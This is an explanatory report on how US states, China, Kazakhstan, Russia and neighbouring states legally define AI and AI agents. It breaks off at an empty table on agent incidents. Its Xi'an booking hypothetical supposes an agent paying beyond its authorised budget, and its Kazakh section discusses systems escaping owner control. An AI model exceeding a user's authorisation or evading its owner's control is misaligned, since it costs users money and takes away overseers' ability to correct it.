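Imagine a company with call centres in Chicago and Denver that receives 400 applications for 20 jobs in each city. It considers three versions of a screening tool. The first uses logistic regression, trained on the records of past employees, to score each applicant from 0 to 100. The second uses a formula that the personnel manager wrote, which gives ten points for each year of experience and twenty for a second language. With either of these, recruiters interview the 60 highest scorers. The third uses a language model to write a paragraph about each applicant, with no score or recommendation.

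| Version of the tool | Illinois | Colorado, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned score | AI | covered |
| Manager's formula, in a web application | probably not AI | covered |
| Manager's formula, in a spreadsheet that recruiters have to interpret | probably not AI | exempt |
| Written summaries, no score | AI | probably not covered |

The two states disagree about both the formula and the summaries. Illinois is narrower on the formula and broader on the summaries. In Illinois, whether a tool counts as AI depends on whether it "infers". The learned score counts because its weights came from data, and Illinois has no equivalent of the exclusions in the EU guidelines. The formula very likely doesn't count, because it came entirely from a person. The language model counts, and Illinois has no test of how much an AI tool influenced the decision. The employer must give notice that it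 uses AI in recruitment or hiring, and must not use AI that has a discriminatory effect. The notice goes to "an employee", which doesn't clearly include job applicants.

In Colorado it does not matter where the formula came from. Both scores decide who gets an interview, so both materially influence an employment decision. The summaries are probably outside the act, which exempts tools that organise information for human review and produce no "score, ranking, recommendation, classification, prediction, or other inference" that influences the result. "Inference" here means a conclusion about a person, whereas in Illinois "infers" describes how the machine works. A summary can easily become a recommendation, for example if the model adds that someone "seems a strong fit". A summary that leaves out an applicant's best qualification may do as much damage without recommending anything.

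The company's duties also differ between the two cities. In Denver it must post a notice before it uses either score. It must then send each of the 380 rejected applicants a plain explanation of the tool's role within thirty days, tell those who ask how to correct wrong data, and offer them a human review as far as is commercially reasonable. It would have none of these duties if it were choosing freelance couriers, because the Colorado act covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship. In Chicago it must give notice but doesn't have to offer an explanation or review.

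Texas would treat the learned score as an AI system but require almost nothing of a private employer. Its ban on discrimination applies only to systems developed or deployed with the intent to discriminate, and a worse result for one group is not enough by itself to prove intent. The Illinois and Texas definitions of AI are nearly identical, but a biased tool that violates the Illinois law could comply with the Texas one.

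The term "automated decision-making technology" also does little by itself to define what a law covers. California's privacy regulator uses it for technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls California's and Colorado's thresholds "vastly different". An employer whose recruiters really weigh an automated score along with other evidence is covered in Colorado but probably not under the California rules.

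### Who might test the definitions first

No state appears to have published an enforcement action or judgment that depended on whether a product met one of these definitions. Colorado's 2024 act never reached enforcement because the court order came before its duties began.

Two well-known cases about AI products went ahead without a legal definition of AI. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patient records, over its claims about how rarely the tool made things up. The case relied on ordinary law against deceptive advertising, so it didn't matter whether the tool was AI. The same year a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination suit proceed against Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. The disputed definition in that case was of "agent" in its old legal sense. The judge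 accepted that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed it part of the job of rejecting applicants.

Courts in Colorado and Texas may take a while to rule on what counts as AI. Only the attorney general can enforce the AI law in either state, and companies usually get sixty days to correct a violation first, so a borderline case is more likely to end in a letter than in a judgment. According to Crenshaw, the office of Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, has indicated that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Illinois put its rules in a civil rights law that lets individuals bring complaints, so a rejected applicant there may be the first person with a reason to argue in court that a scoring formula "infers".

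## How do China's rules define AI?

China's national legislature, the National People's Congress, has not yet defined AI. The country had no dedicated national AI statute on 4 November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among those that the Congress's Standing Committee, which passes most national laws, approved two days later. Government departments have instead regulated AI one technology at a time.

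### What national statutes contain

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has an article on AI. The article directs the state to support research on algorithms, build up training data and computing power, improve ethical norms and monitor risks. The law does not define AI. As with the US defence act of 2018, this vagueness matters little, because the article imposes no obligations on companies.

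The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 defines a narrower term, *automated decision-making*. The term covers a computer program that automatically analyses or assesses a person's habits, interests, finances, health or credit and makes a decision. The program does not have to learn, so one that applies a points formula written by a landlord could count, as it will under Colorado's new act.

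China is moving slowly toward a general AI law. Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法,专家建议* (2026) reports that the State Council promised in its 2026 plan to speed up work on a comprehensive law, while the Standing Committee's plan lists the subject only as a preparatory project. The law's drafters could start from a voluntary 2022 national standard on AI terminology, which describes an AI system as an engineered system that produces content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people define. This was the international wording at the time, including the reference to human-defined objectives, which the OECD dropped a year later.

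### Five rules for five kinds of technology

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has issued five main sets of rules, usually together with other ministries.

| Rules | In force from | What they define | What the technology does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms (2021) | March 2022 | five classes of algorithm that provide information to users | ranks, filters, pushes, schedules |
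| Deep synthesis (2022) | January 2023 | techniques such as deep learning and virtual reality that make text, images, sound, video or virtual scenes | synthesises content |
| Generative AI services (2023) | August 2023 | models and related technology able to generate text, images, audio, video and other content | generates content |
| Labelling (2025) | September 2025 | information that AI technology has generated or synthesised | generates content |
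| Human-like interactive AI (2025 draft) | July 2026 | services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication style and interact emotionally | keeps people company |

The recommendation rules do not mention inference. They cover an online shop that sorts its products by a formula its owner wrote, because the shop is ranking information for users. The deep synthesis rules do not require learning, so they can cover a virtual reality scene that a programmer built entirely by hand. Neither set of rules has to separate AI from ordinary software, a problem that takes up much of the European Commission's guidelines.

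The CAC defined generative AI more narrowly. Its April 2023 draft covered technology that generates content from "algorithms, models or rules". The final text, published three months later, refers only to models and related technology. Dropping "rules" probably excludes programs like ELIZA, which picks its replies from a script. The final definition also depends on what a model *can* generate, so it still covers a language model that a firm uses only to sort its post. But the firm has no duties under these rules, because they apply only to services that offer generated content to the public.

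The labelling rules define AI-generated content but not "AI technology". This omission matters little because they take their scope from the three earlier sets of rules. They require a visible notice on the content and a hidden one in the file's metadata (Zhong 2026, *破解AI治理难题,立法该如何发力?*).

The rules on human-like AI, which took effect in July 2026 according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), have more of a problem here. The December 2025 draft also covered services that use "AI technology" without defining the term, and it relied mostly on human likeness to set its scope. This is a kind of imitation definition, but it concerns personality and manner rather than the power to reason. That suits the purpose quite well, since the CAC worries about people becoming attached to companion chatbots, and people can become attached to a simple program, as ELIZA's users did. But the draft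 left open whether a scripted companion of that kind uses "AI technology".

None of the five definitions mentions autonomy, adaptiveness or objectives. Separate research ethics rules from 2023 do mention autonomy. They require an extra expert review before anyone develops "highly autonomous" decision-making systems for situations that put safety or health at risk, but don't specify how much autonomy counts as high. These rules treat high autonomy as a reason for closer scrutiny, whereas a system needs only a little autonomy to meet the EU definition of AI.

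### Human intelligence as the measure in Shenzhen and Shanghai

Some local laws do contain a general definition of AI. Shenzhen and Shanghai both passed regulations in 2022 to promote the AI industry, and both used the imitation model that the US Congress had taken from the textbooks.

- **Shenzhen** defines AI as the simulation, extension or expansion of human intelligence by computers or devices they control, through methods such as perceiving the environment, acquiring knowledge and deduction.
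- **Shanghai** defines it as the "theories, methods, technologies and application systems" that use computers to simulate, extend and expand human intelligence, perceive the environment, acquire knowledge and use it to get the best results.

Shanghai's definition includes theories because its wording comes almost unchanged from a 2018 white paper on technical standards. Including them makes sense for funding, but a city could hardly require a safety assessment of a theory. The phrase "the best results" resembles the "act rationally" item in the US defence act and is the closest either city's definition comes to requiring an objective.

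Shenzhen's definition lists methods only as examples, so deduction alone might be enough for a system to qualify as AI. An expert system would then fit easily, and arguably so would a pocket calculator. Shanghai's definition seems to require a system to perceive, acquire knowledge and use it. This requirement excludes the calculator, but an expert system also fits less easily because its makers supply its knowledge.

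Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, told Outlook Weekly's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) that the 2022 laws were meant to help the industry get started, before large models had reached the public. A broad definition causes few problems in a law that mostly offers support, but it causes more as duties are added. Jiangsu, Nanjing, Suzhou, Wuxi, Xiamen, Hangzhou, Guangdong and Guangzhou all had AI regulations in draft by October 2026. These drafts still have "promotion" in their titles, but they contain firmer rules on safety. The Jiangsu draft would require AI providers to explain algorithmic decisions in public administration, health care, finance and justice to the people affected. If Jiangsu adopted Shenzhen's definition, a hospital would have to decide whether its appointment software simulates human intelligence.

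In August 2023, a group of scholars led from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a draft national AI law, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0* (2023). Its definition of AI is much closer to the OECD's than to the two cities'. It covers automated systems that operate with some degree of autonomy, serve particular objectives and can influence physical or virtual environments by means such as prediction and recommendation. Unlike the cities' definitions, it does not compare AI with people. It also does not require inference, so it covers thermostats. The scholars limited the effect of this breadth by listing the higher-risk AI that would need a licence, much as the EU did with its risk categories.

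### What Beijing has issued on agents

Chinese officials did not settle on a word for AI agents until recently. DigiChina's *How China talks about 'agentic AI'* found both *zhineng daili* ("intelligent agent") and *zhinengti* ("intelligent entity") in use, sometimes by the same state research institute, and took this as a sign that the definition was still forming. *Daili* is also the Civil Code's word for legal agency, in which one person acts on another's behalf and binds them. *Zhinengti* does not have this legal meaning. It has since become the usual term in official documents, so Chinese law has avoided the confusion that *agente* could cause in Brazil's bill.

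The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70% adoption for new smart devices, agents and similar applications by 2027, although there was no legal definition of an agent. In December the Internet Society of China, an industry body, published a voluntary standard that defines the term, *基于大模型的智能体应用场景能力要求* (2025).

On 8 May 2026, the CAC and China's economic planning agency and industry ministry issued the main document, the *Implementation Opinions* on agents. The English version in the newsletter Sinocism, printed beside the Chinese text, describes agents as intelligent systems with "autonomous capabilities" to perceive, remember, decide, interact and carry out tasks. It also describes them as "an important form" of AI products and services. Agents are therefore a kind of AI, but no national law defines AI.

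The definition requires five capabilities, joined by "and". In Chinese the word for "autonomous" appears once, before "perception", and could modify only that word or the whole list. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* keeps the ambiguity with "capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making". If every capability must be autonomous, an agent that asks its user to approve each action might not count as an agent, because it never executes anything without permission. The ministries can't have intended that, since the same document provides for decisions that only the user may take. The rest of the text fits better with a weaker reading, which requires only some independence in at least one capability.

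Memory is also required. An agent that keeps a record of its steps during a job presumably has enough, even if it retains nothing afterwards. A robot vacuum that maps the living room has memory, perception and execution, decides where to go next, and interacts if it takes spoken orders, so it may well be an agent. The ministries would probably accept this, since the *Opinions* encourage "embodied agents" for cleaning.

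The more original part of the *Opinions* is the call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone. The user keeps the right to know about the agent's autonomous decisions and the final say over them, and the agent must stay within its authorisation. Autonomy is therefore defined for each decision, so the same agent can have a lot of it when choosing a search term and none when making a bank transfer. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions* (2026), an official from the agency named agents' "high autonomy" and their elevated permissions together as the source of leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. The distinction between autonomy and permissions is close to the one Singapore's IMDA draws between autonomy and action-space, and it is missing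 from every statutory definition in Europe and the Americas discussed so far.

But the *Opinions* are a policy document with no penalties or effective date, and they mostly tell officials what to develop, study or explore. Agents in sensitive sectors are to face filing, testing and product recalls "in accordance with laws", so another rule has to supply the power to impose these requirements. The consultancy Trivium China, in *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026), describes them as high-level opinions, which seems right. Zhao, in *China's new AI rules*, groups them with the 2026 measures on ethics and human-like AI in a move towards more detailed, operational rules. That description fits the measures on human-like AI better than it fits the *Opinions*. A company that let its agent overstep a user's authorisation would go against the *Opinions*, but it could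 be fined only if it also broke another rule.

### Why the rules come quickly and what they miss

*Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), a taxonomy of AI regulation, classifies China's approach as technology-based and those of the EU, Canada and Brazil as targeting applications as well. The technology-based label fits the generative AI rules the paper examined, but it fits the 2026 rules on human-like AI less well because they cover emotional companionship, which is a use of the technology.

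The main advantage of narrow rules is speed. China issued its final rules on generative AI less than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, and its rules on human-like AI took effect about seven months after the first draft. The EU took more than three years to go from a proposal to a law in force. Zhi Zhenfeng, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended this "small, quick, agile" style to Legal Daily, arguing that AI's uses differ so much that a single law covering them all risks being reduced to empty principles. A ministry can also revise one definition without reopening the others, so if "generative AI" goes out of date, the recommendation rules are unaffected.

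One drawback of these narrow rules is that they overlap. A public chatbot can fall under the rules on recommendation, deep synthesis, generative AI and labelling at once, and companies complain of duplicated compliance. A draft AI law that Zhejiang University scholars published in October 2026 tries to address this, according to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026). The narrow rules also rank low in the legal order. Zeng Lin, a lawyer whom Zhong interviewed, pointed out that a court can use the generative AI rules to judge how careful a company should have been, but not as the direct basis for deciding a copyright claim. Zhi favours quick rules but wants to move algorithm filing and safety assessment into higher-ranking law eventually.

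The less visible drawback is that four of the five rules were written around information. Their drafters focused on what software might show a person on a screen and did not really consider software that acts on the person's behalf.

### An agent that books a trip

Chinese consumers already use such software. In February 2026, Alibaba's assistant Qwen let people order milk tea by asking for it, and the promotion was so popular that it temporarily crashed the servers (Ma, 2026, *端侧智能体将走向何方*). Huanqiu's commentary on the *Opinions*, *为何要给"会干活的AI"立规矩?* (2026), gives automatic ticket booking as an example of what agents do and warns that a mistake by software with such wide permissions is worse than a wrong answer.

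Suppose Ms Lin, in Shanghai, asks an assistant on her phone to arrange a weekend in Xi'an for at most 2,000 yuan. The assistant has access to her travel account and mobile wallet.

| What the agent does | Which Chinese definition fits |
|---|---|
| asks her which dates suit | generative AI |
| lists hotels in order of suitability | recommendation algorithms |
| picks one on the basis of her past stays | automated decision-making |
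| enters her identity number on the hotel's site | none for AI; the law on personal information applies anyway |
| pays | none |
| sends her a summary of the trip | generative AI, and labelling |

The assistant offers generated text to the public, so its provider has to comply with the rules on generative AI. Those rules cover lawful training data, illegal content and labels, none of which the payment involves. A determined regulator could argue that the payment instruction is text that the model generated. That may be technically true, but a label on it would not inform anyone, because only the wallet company's computer processes the instruction.

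The recommendation rules come closest to covering the purchase. One of their five classes is "scheduling and decision-making", which includes the algorithms that assign orders to couriers. But the definition requires that the algorithm be used to provide information to users, and the hotel booking leaves Ms Lin with a debt rather than information.

The gap would widen if her employer ran the same software to book staff travel. The generative AI rules exempt organisations that use the technology without offering it to the public, so fewer AI rules would apply to an agent that spends the company's money than to a public chatbot that writes poems.

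The *Opinions* do fit, in both cases. The agent perceives web pages, remembers her preferences, decides, deals with other systems and pays. They even list online shopping and bill payment among the uses that the government wants to promote. What they leave unsettled is which decisions belong to whom. Take three hotels:

- At 1,900 yuan including trains, the agent is within its authorisation and can pay.
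- At 2,080 yuan it has to ask.
- Two rooms both fit the budget, a refundable one at 1,990 and a non-refundable one at 1,850. The agent may presumably choose, and it takes the cheaper one. Ms Lin still has the final say in principle, but the money is gone.

Older law fills part of the gap without defining AI. Under the E-Commerce Law of 2018, a contract made through an automatic information system binds the person using the system, so Ms Lin has bought the room. Under the same law, users should check the amount and the payee before they send a payment instruction, which she cannot do if the agent sends it while she is asleep. The payment company must bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless it can prove that the user was at fault. If the agent pays 2,080 yuan without asking, Ms Lin has authorised its access to the wallet but not that sum, and the law doesn't settle whether the payment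 is unauthorised.

A judge would have some guidance, though not from any definition. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on disputes involving AI. At its launch Li Jian, a senior judge, said that a party's liability for infringing AI-generated content should match its capacity to control the risk and its duty of care (Cheng 2026, *最高法为AI划红线,划出创新的确定性*). Li was talking about copyright, but the same principle applied to the hotel room would point first to the developer, who could have built in a limit that the agent could not exceed.

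## How do Kazakhstan, Russia and other post-Soviet states define AI?

Like local laws in Shenzhen and Shanghai, Kazakhstan's AI law compares AI with human intelligence, but it applies nationally and imposes duties, while the local laws mostly offer support to industry. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev signed *On Artificial Intelligence* (Republic of Kazakhstan, 2025) on 17 November 2025, and it took effect on 18 January 2026. *Current Issues in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Kazakhstan* (Khamidullina and Greshnikov, 2026), by two lawyers at the Kazakh firm Aequitas, calls it the first dedicated AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, the trade bloc of Russia, Kazakhstan, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Armenia.

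### Kazakhstan's definition, phrase by phrase

Article 1 defines AI as the "functional ability to imitate cognitive functions characteristic of humans", with results "comparable to or superior to the results of human intellectual activity". Each phrase adds something:

- "Functional ability" makes AI something a machine can do, where most laws make it a kind of machine. Nobody can own or sell an ability, so the law needs a separate term for the products it regulates.
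- "To imitate" is the test of likeness that the US Congress used in 2018. The law doesn't specify whether a machine must copy the way people think or only what they achieve by thinking.
- "Cognitive functions characteristic of humans" comes without a list. Psychologists usually include memory and calculation, so on a literal reading the phrase excludes neither a database nor a pocket calculator.
- "Comparable to or superior to" sets a standard of quality, which the EU definition lacks. A hopeless translation program can be AI in the EU, while in Kazakhstan its maker could argue that it is too bad to count.

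The definition in Article 1 of Kazakhstan's AI law does not mention objectives, autonomy or inference. However, Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*, relaying the president's office, reported that the law would recognise AI as "a tool used by humans to achieve specific objectives". This is close to "human-defined objectives", a phrase the OECD has since dropped from its own definition.

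### An AI system needs a model that can learn

Article 1 defines an AI system as an "object of information technology", a broad Kazakh legal term for software and information systems, that runs on one or more AI models. In an earlier draft of the law, the system ran on "artificial intelligence" instead. The final definition of a system therefore depends directly on the definition of a model, not on the definition of AI. Khamidullina and Greshnikov credit the definition of AI with separating AI systems from other digital products, but going by the wording, the definition of a model mostly does this.

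Kazakhstan defines an AI model as a software product for "specialized tasks" that can adapt to changing conditions, learn from accumulated experience and optimise its own processes and results. The definition joins these abilities with "and", so a model needs all three. Adaptiveness is therefore required in Kazakhstan, while it is optional in the EU definition and missing from the American state definitions of AI.

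Read strictly, this excludes the frozen spam filter and any chatbot whose language model stays fixed after training. A general-purpose language model fits badly with "specialized tasks" in any case. The drafters can't have intended to exclude chatbots, since the same law has rules on text prompts and on labels for synthetic images and video.

Article 1 also allows a broader reading. It defines training a model as processing data to "form or improve" its ability to perform intellectual tasks. If training can form that ability, something can be a model before it has learned anything, and "capable of learning" can refer to learning before release. The frozen filter then qualifies because it learned once. A pocket calculator and an expert system whose rules all came from doctors still don't qualify, although the European Commission counts early expert systems of that kind as AI. The definition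 of a model therefore excludes much of the simple software that an imitation definition includes.

The separate definition of AI might still matter in borderline cases, because the full term is "artificial intelligence model". A shop that forecasts sales using a model with weights learned from data could argue that the model imitates no human cognitive function and is therefore not an AI model. The argument is weak, because shopkeepers have long forecast sales by reasoning from past sales.

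These definitions may not settle what counts as AI, because Article 13 lets the responsible ministry approve criteria for deciding which information technology objects are AI systems. This raises the same problem as the "living law" proposed in Brazil. One advantage is that the ministry can quickly decide whether the frozen filter is an AI system, without a lawsuit.

Kazakhstan's parliament has already changed the definition of an AI system, the ministry's power to set criteria and the paragraph on risk levels, through a law of 24 June 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Kazakhstan new amendments to personal data legislation* (2026) lists the law's subjects as digitalisation, personal data, road traffic and transport technology, and the Kazakh Senate's record shows that it began as a bill on road safety and driver training. All three provisions contained the phrase "object of information technology",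 so the amendment probably replaced an outdated term without changing the substance. The official database shows no changes from this law to the definitions of AI and of a model, or to the classes of autonomy.

### Results that include actions

The Kazakh law's definition of a "result" of an AI system's activity suits AI agents better than equivalent definitions elsewhere, because it covers "actions, including work and/or services" as well as information and decisions. The EU's examples of outputs include decisions but not actions, and most of China's rules concern information that software shows to people. In Kazakhstan, a hotel booking made by an agent is a result. Article 21 makes owners and holders responsible for ensuring that results comply with the law, so they are responsible for what an agent does as well as what it writes.

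Kazakhstan's law defines a "user" as a person who uses an AI system for a specific function or task. The earlier draft gave every individual affected by an AI-assisted decision the right to learn how the processing worked and how to object. The final Article 7 gives that right to "the user" about whom the system helps to decide. An applicant whose bank runs a scoring model has probably never used the model, and so may not have the right. The drafters may only have been trying to make their terms consistent, and the country's data protection law separately covers decisions made solely by automated processing.

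### Three classes of autonomy

Article 17 sorts AI systems by their "degree of independence in decision-making and impact on the user". Where other definitions require only some autonomy or none, Kazakhstan has a scale:

| Class | What the system does | What a person can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Low autonomy | processes data and forms "recommendations, forecasts or decision options" | the final choice and actions are "always carried out by a person" |
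| Medium autonomy | processes data and decides autonomously | a person keeps "the ability to correct or cancel such decisions" |
| High autonomy | processes data and decides autonomously | correction or cancellation is "completely excluded or technically impossible" |

The scale measures how much control people retain, not how capable the system is, how many steps it takes or how long it runs. A simple program that irrevocably blocks a bank card has high autonomy, and a very capable research agent has low autonomy if its user approves everything it does.

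A system's autonomy class also has little effect for now. Article 17 leaves the special rules for highly autonomous systems to other laws and attaches no duty to the other two classes. The heavier duties, such as extended documentation, depend on a separate risk ranking, which owners and holders apply to their own systems. The ranking is based on what would happen if the system were disrupted or stopped. That criterion suits a power grid, but it assumes that the danger lies in the system breaking down. An agent that sends thousands of customers a false price may be running without interruption, and stopping it would limit the harm.

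### The ban that disappeared

The classes were different when the bill reached the Mazhilis, the lower house of parliament, in February 2025. Tengrinews' *Kazakhstan to ban creation of fully autonomous AI* described three categories: assistants that leave the final decision to the user, semi-autonomous systems that decide within limits a person has set, and fully autonomous systems that make decisions "regardless of pre-set parameters" and outside their owner's control. The draft banned creating fully autonomous systems or putting them on the market.

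The September 2025 text on the Mazhilis website no longer contained the ban and already had the three classes in their final wording. The draft's top class was quite different from the final one. It covered fully autonomous systems, described as those that did not follow their parameters and escaped their owners' control. Such systems would more likely arise by accident than by design, since no company sets out to sell software that its customers can't control, so the ban would have affected very few planned products. The draft's categories also left a gap, because a system that did not follow its parameters but still responded to a stop command fit neither the second category nor the third.

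The final top class is much more ordinary. It includes a system that cuts the gas in a fraction of a second when it predicts an explosion, because nobody could override the decision in time, which may be exactly why the owner wants it. If parliament had kept the ban but adopted the new wording, it would have outlawed safety equipment. It is unclear whether parliament deleted the ban for this reason, but the two changes are consistent with each other.

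The draft also said that a system "must always remain" under the control of its owner, holder and user, which treated control as a property of the machine. Article 8 of the law instead obliges these people to ensure continuous control, to an extent that depends on their role. Making people responsible is an improvement, but the duty is hard to reconcile with the top class of systems, whose decisions nobody can reverse. The owner of such a system can still test it, limit what it has access to and switch it off, and "continuous control" presumably means at least that much.

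### An agent that nobody stops in time

Suppose a furniture retailer in Almaty uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads each complaint, looks up the order and decides in six seconds, which makes 600 decisions an hour. A supervisor needs about a minute to check one. The retailer could set the agent up in four ways:

| Arrangement | Likely class |
|---|---|
| The agent prepares each refund and a clerk decides whether to pay it | low |
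| The agent orders the refund, the bank holds it for a day and the supervisor can cancel it | medium |
| The agent pays at once, and the supervisor can switch the agent off | disputed |
| The agent pays at once, and the staff have no way to intervene | high |

The same model runs in all four, so the class depends on the software and payment arrangements around it. The classes also refer to what a system is "designed" or "intended" for, so it is less clear what happens when a retailer changes a setting the developer left open.

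In the second arrangement, the supervisor can check only 60 of the 600 refunds that the agent orders each hour, so at least nine in ten take effect without review. Under the law's wording, the system still has medium autonomy, because the law requires only that a person be able to cancel any given decision.

The third arrangement is the hardest to place. A supervisor who happened to be watching could stop the agent before it paid, but will normally find out afterwards. There are two ways to read the text:

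- If "cancel" includes preventing a decision from taking effect, the supervisor has the ability in principle and the system belongs in the medium class. The word "completely" supports this, since a slim chance of intervening is more than none.
- If "cancel" means undoing a decision already made, it is too late once the money leaves the account. Switching the agent off doesn't bring the payment back, and asking the customer to return it is a new request that the customer can refuse. The system would then belong in the high class.

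The second reading seems better for payments, because Article 17 refers to cancelling decisions, not stopping systems. But it works awkwardly for agents that do many kinds of work. The refund agent's choice of database is easy to reverse, its e-mail to the customer is not, and its payment may or may not be. Kazakhstan assigns one class to the whole system, whereas China's 2026 policy on agents sets boundaries decision by decision. The sensible approach in Kazakhstan is probably to classify a system by its least reversible decision that affects someone, so that a company can't offset one irrevocable decision with many harmless ones.

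A court could also rely on Article 8 against purely nominal supervision, since a person who never has time to look at a decision is hardly exercising continuous control. That would show that the retailer had broken a duty, but it wouldn't change the agent's class.

The Russian and Kazakh texts also differ. The Russian text says that correction is completely excluded or technically impossible, while the Kazakh text has a phrase closer to "altogether impossible" in place of "completely excluded". If a bank's internal rules forbid staff to overrule its credit model, the bank has excluded correction, but an employee with the right password could still correct a decision. The model therefore fits the high class more easily in Russian than in Kazakh.

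In Shpakov's newspaper column *ИИ: без греха, но с погрешностью* (2026), Yekaterina Smyshlyayeva, who helped draft the law as a member of parliament, takes a simpler view of responsibility. She calls AI an auxiliary tool and says that whoever must take a decision is answerable for its quality. The draft used "auxiliary" only for its lowest category. Calling AI an auxiliary tool fits the refund agent less well than a system whose recommendations a clerk reads and signs, because the person who "must take" the refund decision never sees it. Khamidullina and Greshnikov add that the law doesn't define a developer, and that the Civil Code has no special rules on damage from an AI system's autonomous actions.

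### Russia and the search without a preset algorithm

Kazakhstan's definition derives from an earlier Russian one. Russia's national AI strategy, which President Vladimir Putin approved in October 2019, describes AI as a set of technological solutions that can imitate human cognitive functions, including self-learning and the search for solutions without a preset algorithm. In specific tasks, the set must achieve results at least comparable to those of human intellectual activity. It includes computing infrastructure, software, processes and services, so servers count as part of the AI under this definition.

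A federal law of April 2020 repeated the definition for a five-year experiment in Moscow, which began that July. The experiment let registered companies develop AI under relaxed rules, including those on the use of anonymised personal data. A broad definition had few drawbacks in this law, as in the American defence act.

The phrase "without a preset algorithm" plays roughly the same role as "infers" in the EU definition, but it is harder to apply to a finished product. The frozen spam filter sorts an e-mail by adding up fixed weights in a fixed order, which is certainly a preset algorithm. Only its training involved a search. The phrase fits an agent better, because nobody writes down in advance which pages the agent will open to find a refund policy.

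The word "including" is also ambiguous, since self-learning might be a required element of AI or merely an example of a cognitive function. Putin's February 2024 revision of the strategy dropped self-learning from the definition and kept the search for solutions. It also changed the standard to results comparable to people's "or exceeding them". Kazakhstan's law uses the same Russian words for this last phrase.

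| Text | What AI is | Standard for its results | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2019 strategy and 2020 Moscow law | a set of technological solutions | at least comparable to people's | named as a cognitive function |
| Russia, 2024 strategy | a set of technological solutions | comparable or superior | no longer named |
| Kazakhstan, early 2025 draft | an information and communication technology | none, but it imitates or surpasses human cognition | not mentioned |
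| Kazakhstan, 2025 law | a functional ability | comparable or superior | required in an AI model |

At the end of 2025 Russia had no general federal AI law in force. A draft that circulated in April 2025 would have classified AI systems by risk. Until parliament passes such a law, the strategy's definition guides officials and the Moscow law's definition applies only to its experiment.

### Which way the neighbours lean

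The Interparliamentary Assembly of the Commonwealth of Independent States, which brings together parliaments from most of the former Soviet Union, adopted a model law on AI technologies in April 2025. Model laws are recommendations that national parliaments can copy, change or ignore. Belarus has no AI statute, but its 2023 government rules appear to follow Russia's 2019 definition. Kyrgyzstan put its rules on AI into a chapter of the Digital Code that its president signed in July 2025. Uzbekistan's lower house gave initial approval in April 2025 to a bill that would add AI provisions to existing laws instead of creating a separate one.

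Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are EU members, so Article 3(1) of the AI Act applies there directly. Moldova and Georgia signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI when it opened in September 2024, and Ukraine signed in 2025. The convention uses the OECD's revised definition almost unchanged. A signature alone doesn't bind a country to that definition, but Moldova and Ukraine are also candidates for EU membership and would have to apply the AI Act on joining. Armenia belongs to both the Council of Europe and the Eurasian Economic Union, so it could plausibly align its definition with members of either.

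Ukraine wrote its own definition earlier. A government policy document of December 2020 describes AI as an organised set of information technologies that performs complex tasks, can create its own knowledge bases and decision models, and can determine how to achieve the tasks set for it. The definition doesn't mention human thought. Its last element describes an agent setting intermediate goals, some years before such products were common, but it still assumes that someone else sets the task.

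### How would anyone prove the imitation?

A company would have to compare its product with people to know whether the product met the Kazakh or Russian definition, but neither definition specifies which people, which task or how close the results must be. Suppose an office assistant and a spam filter each sort the same 1,000 e-mails. The assistant makes 15 mistakes and the filter makes 20, which most people would call comparable. Six months later the spammers have changed their wording, and the filter makes 150 mistakes while the assistant still makes 15. If quality is the test, the filter is no longer AI because it got worse, and a regulator would lose its power over the product just when customers started to complain. Schuett's objection to defining AI by success applies here too.

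A court could avoid this by comparing the kind of result and ignoring its quality. The filter decides whether a message is spam, which people decide by thinking, so the results are comparable even when the filter is bad at it. Russian usage gives this reading some support, because the Civil Code uses "results of intellectual activity" for things like books, inventions and software, and a bad novel qualifies as much as a good one. But the standard then excludes almost nothing, since the calculator's 56 is the same kind of result as an accountant's.

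Definitions based on imitating people are also hard to apply to systems that work differently from people. A chess program may examine millions of positions where a grandmaster considers a few dozen. If imitation means copying the process, the program isn't AI, and nobody could say with confidence which other systems are, because psychologists don't fully know how people choose a move. Kazakhstan's phrase "functional ability" suggests a looser test, under which a system imitates a cognitive function if it does the same job, so the chess program passes because it chooses moves.

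Language models fit the word "imitate" more literally than anything the drafters of 2019 had in mind, since developers first train them to predict the next words in text that people wrote. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, fits it less well. It became stronger than any person at the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, though it would still be AI under the looser test.

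Even the looser test is hard to apply where people have no corresponding ability. Researchers have trained a controller to adjust the magnets around the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor thousands of times a second, which no human does. A lawyer could argue that the definition covers the controller by describing its function broadly, as perceiving a situation and choosing a response, which people also do, or argue that it doesn't by describing the function narrowly, as shaping plasma. The definition gives a judge no reason to prefer either description, and the broad one also fits a thermostat.

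## What do AI agents do that these definitions did not foresee?

The drafters of most definitions seem to have pictured a single program, whose maker finishes it, gives it an aim and decides how far it can act alone. Many AI agents in research and incidents from 2025 and 2026 fit this picture badly. Each of the four cases below challenges one part of it. Some of the evidence comes from tests under conditions that researchers chose, and the rest comes from real use, usually without a comparison group.

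| Case | Assumption | What happened | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
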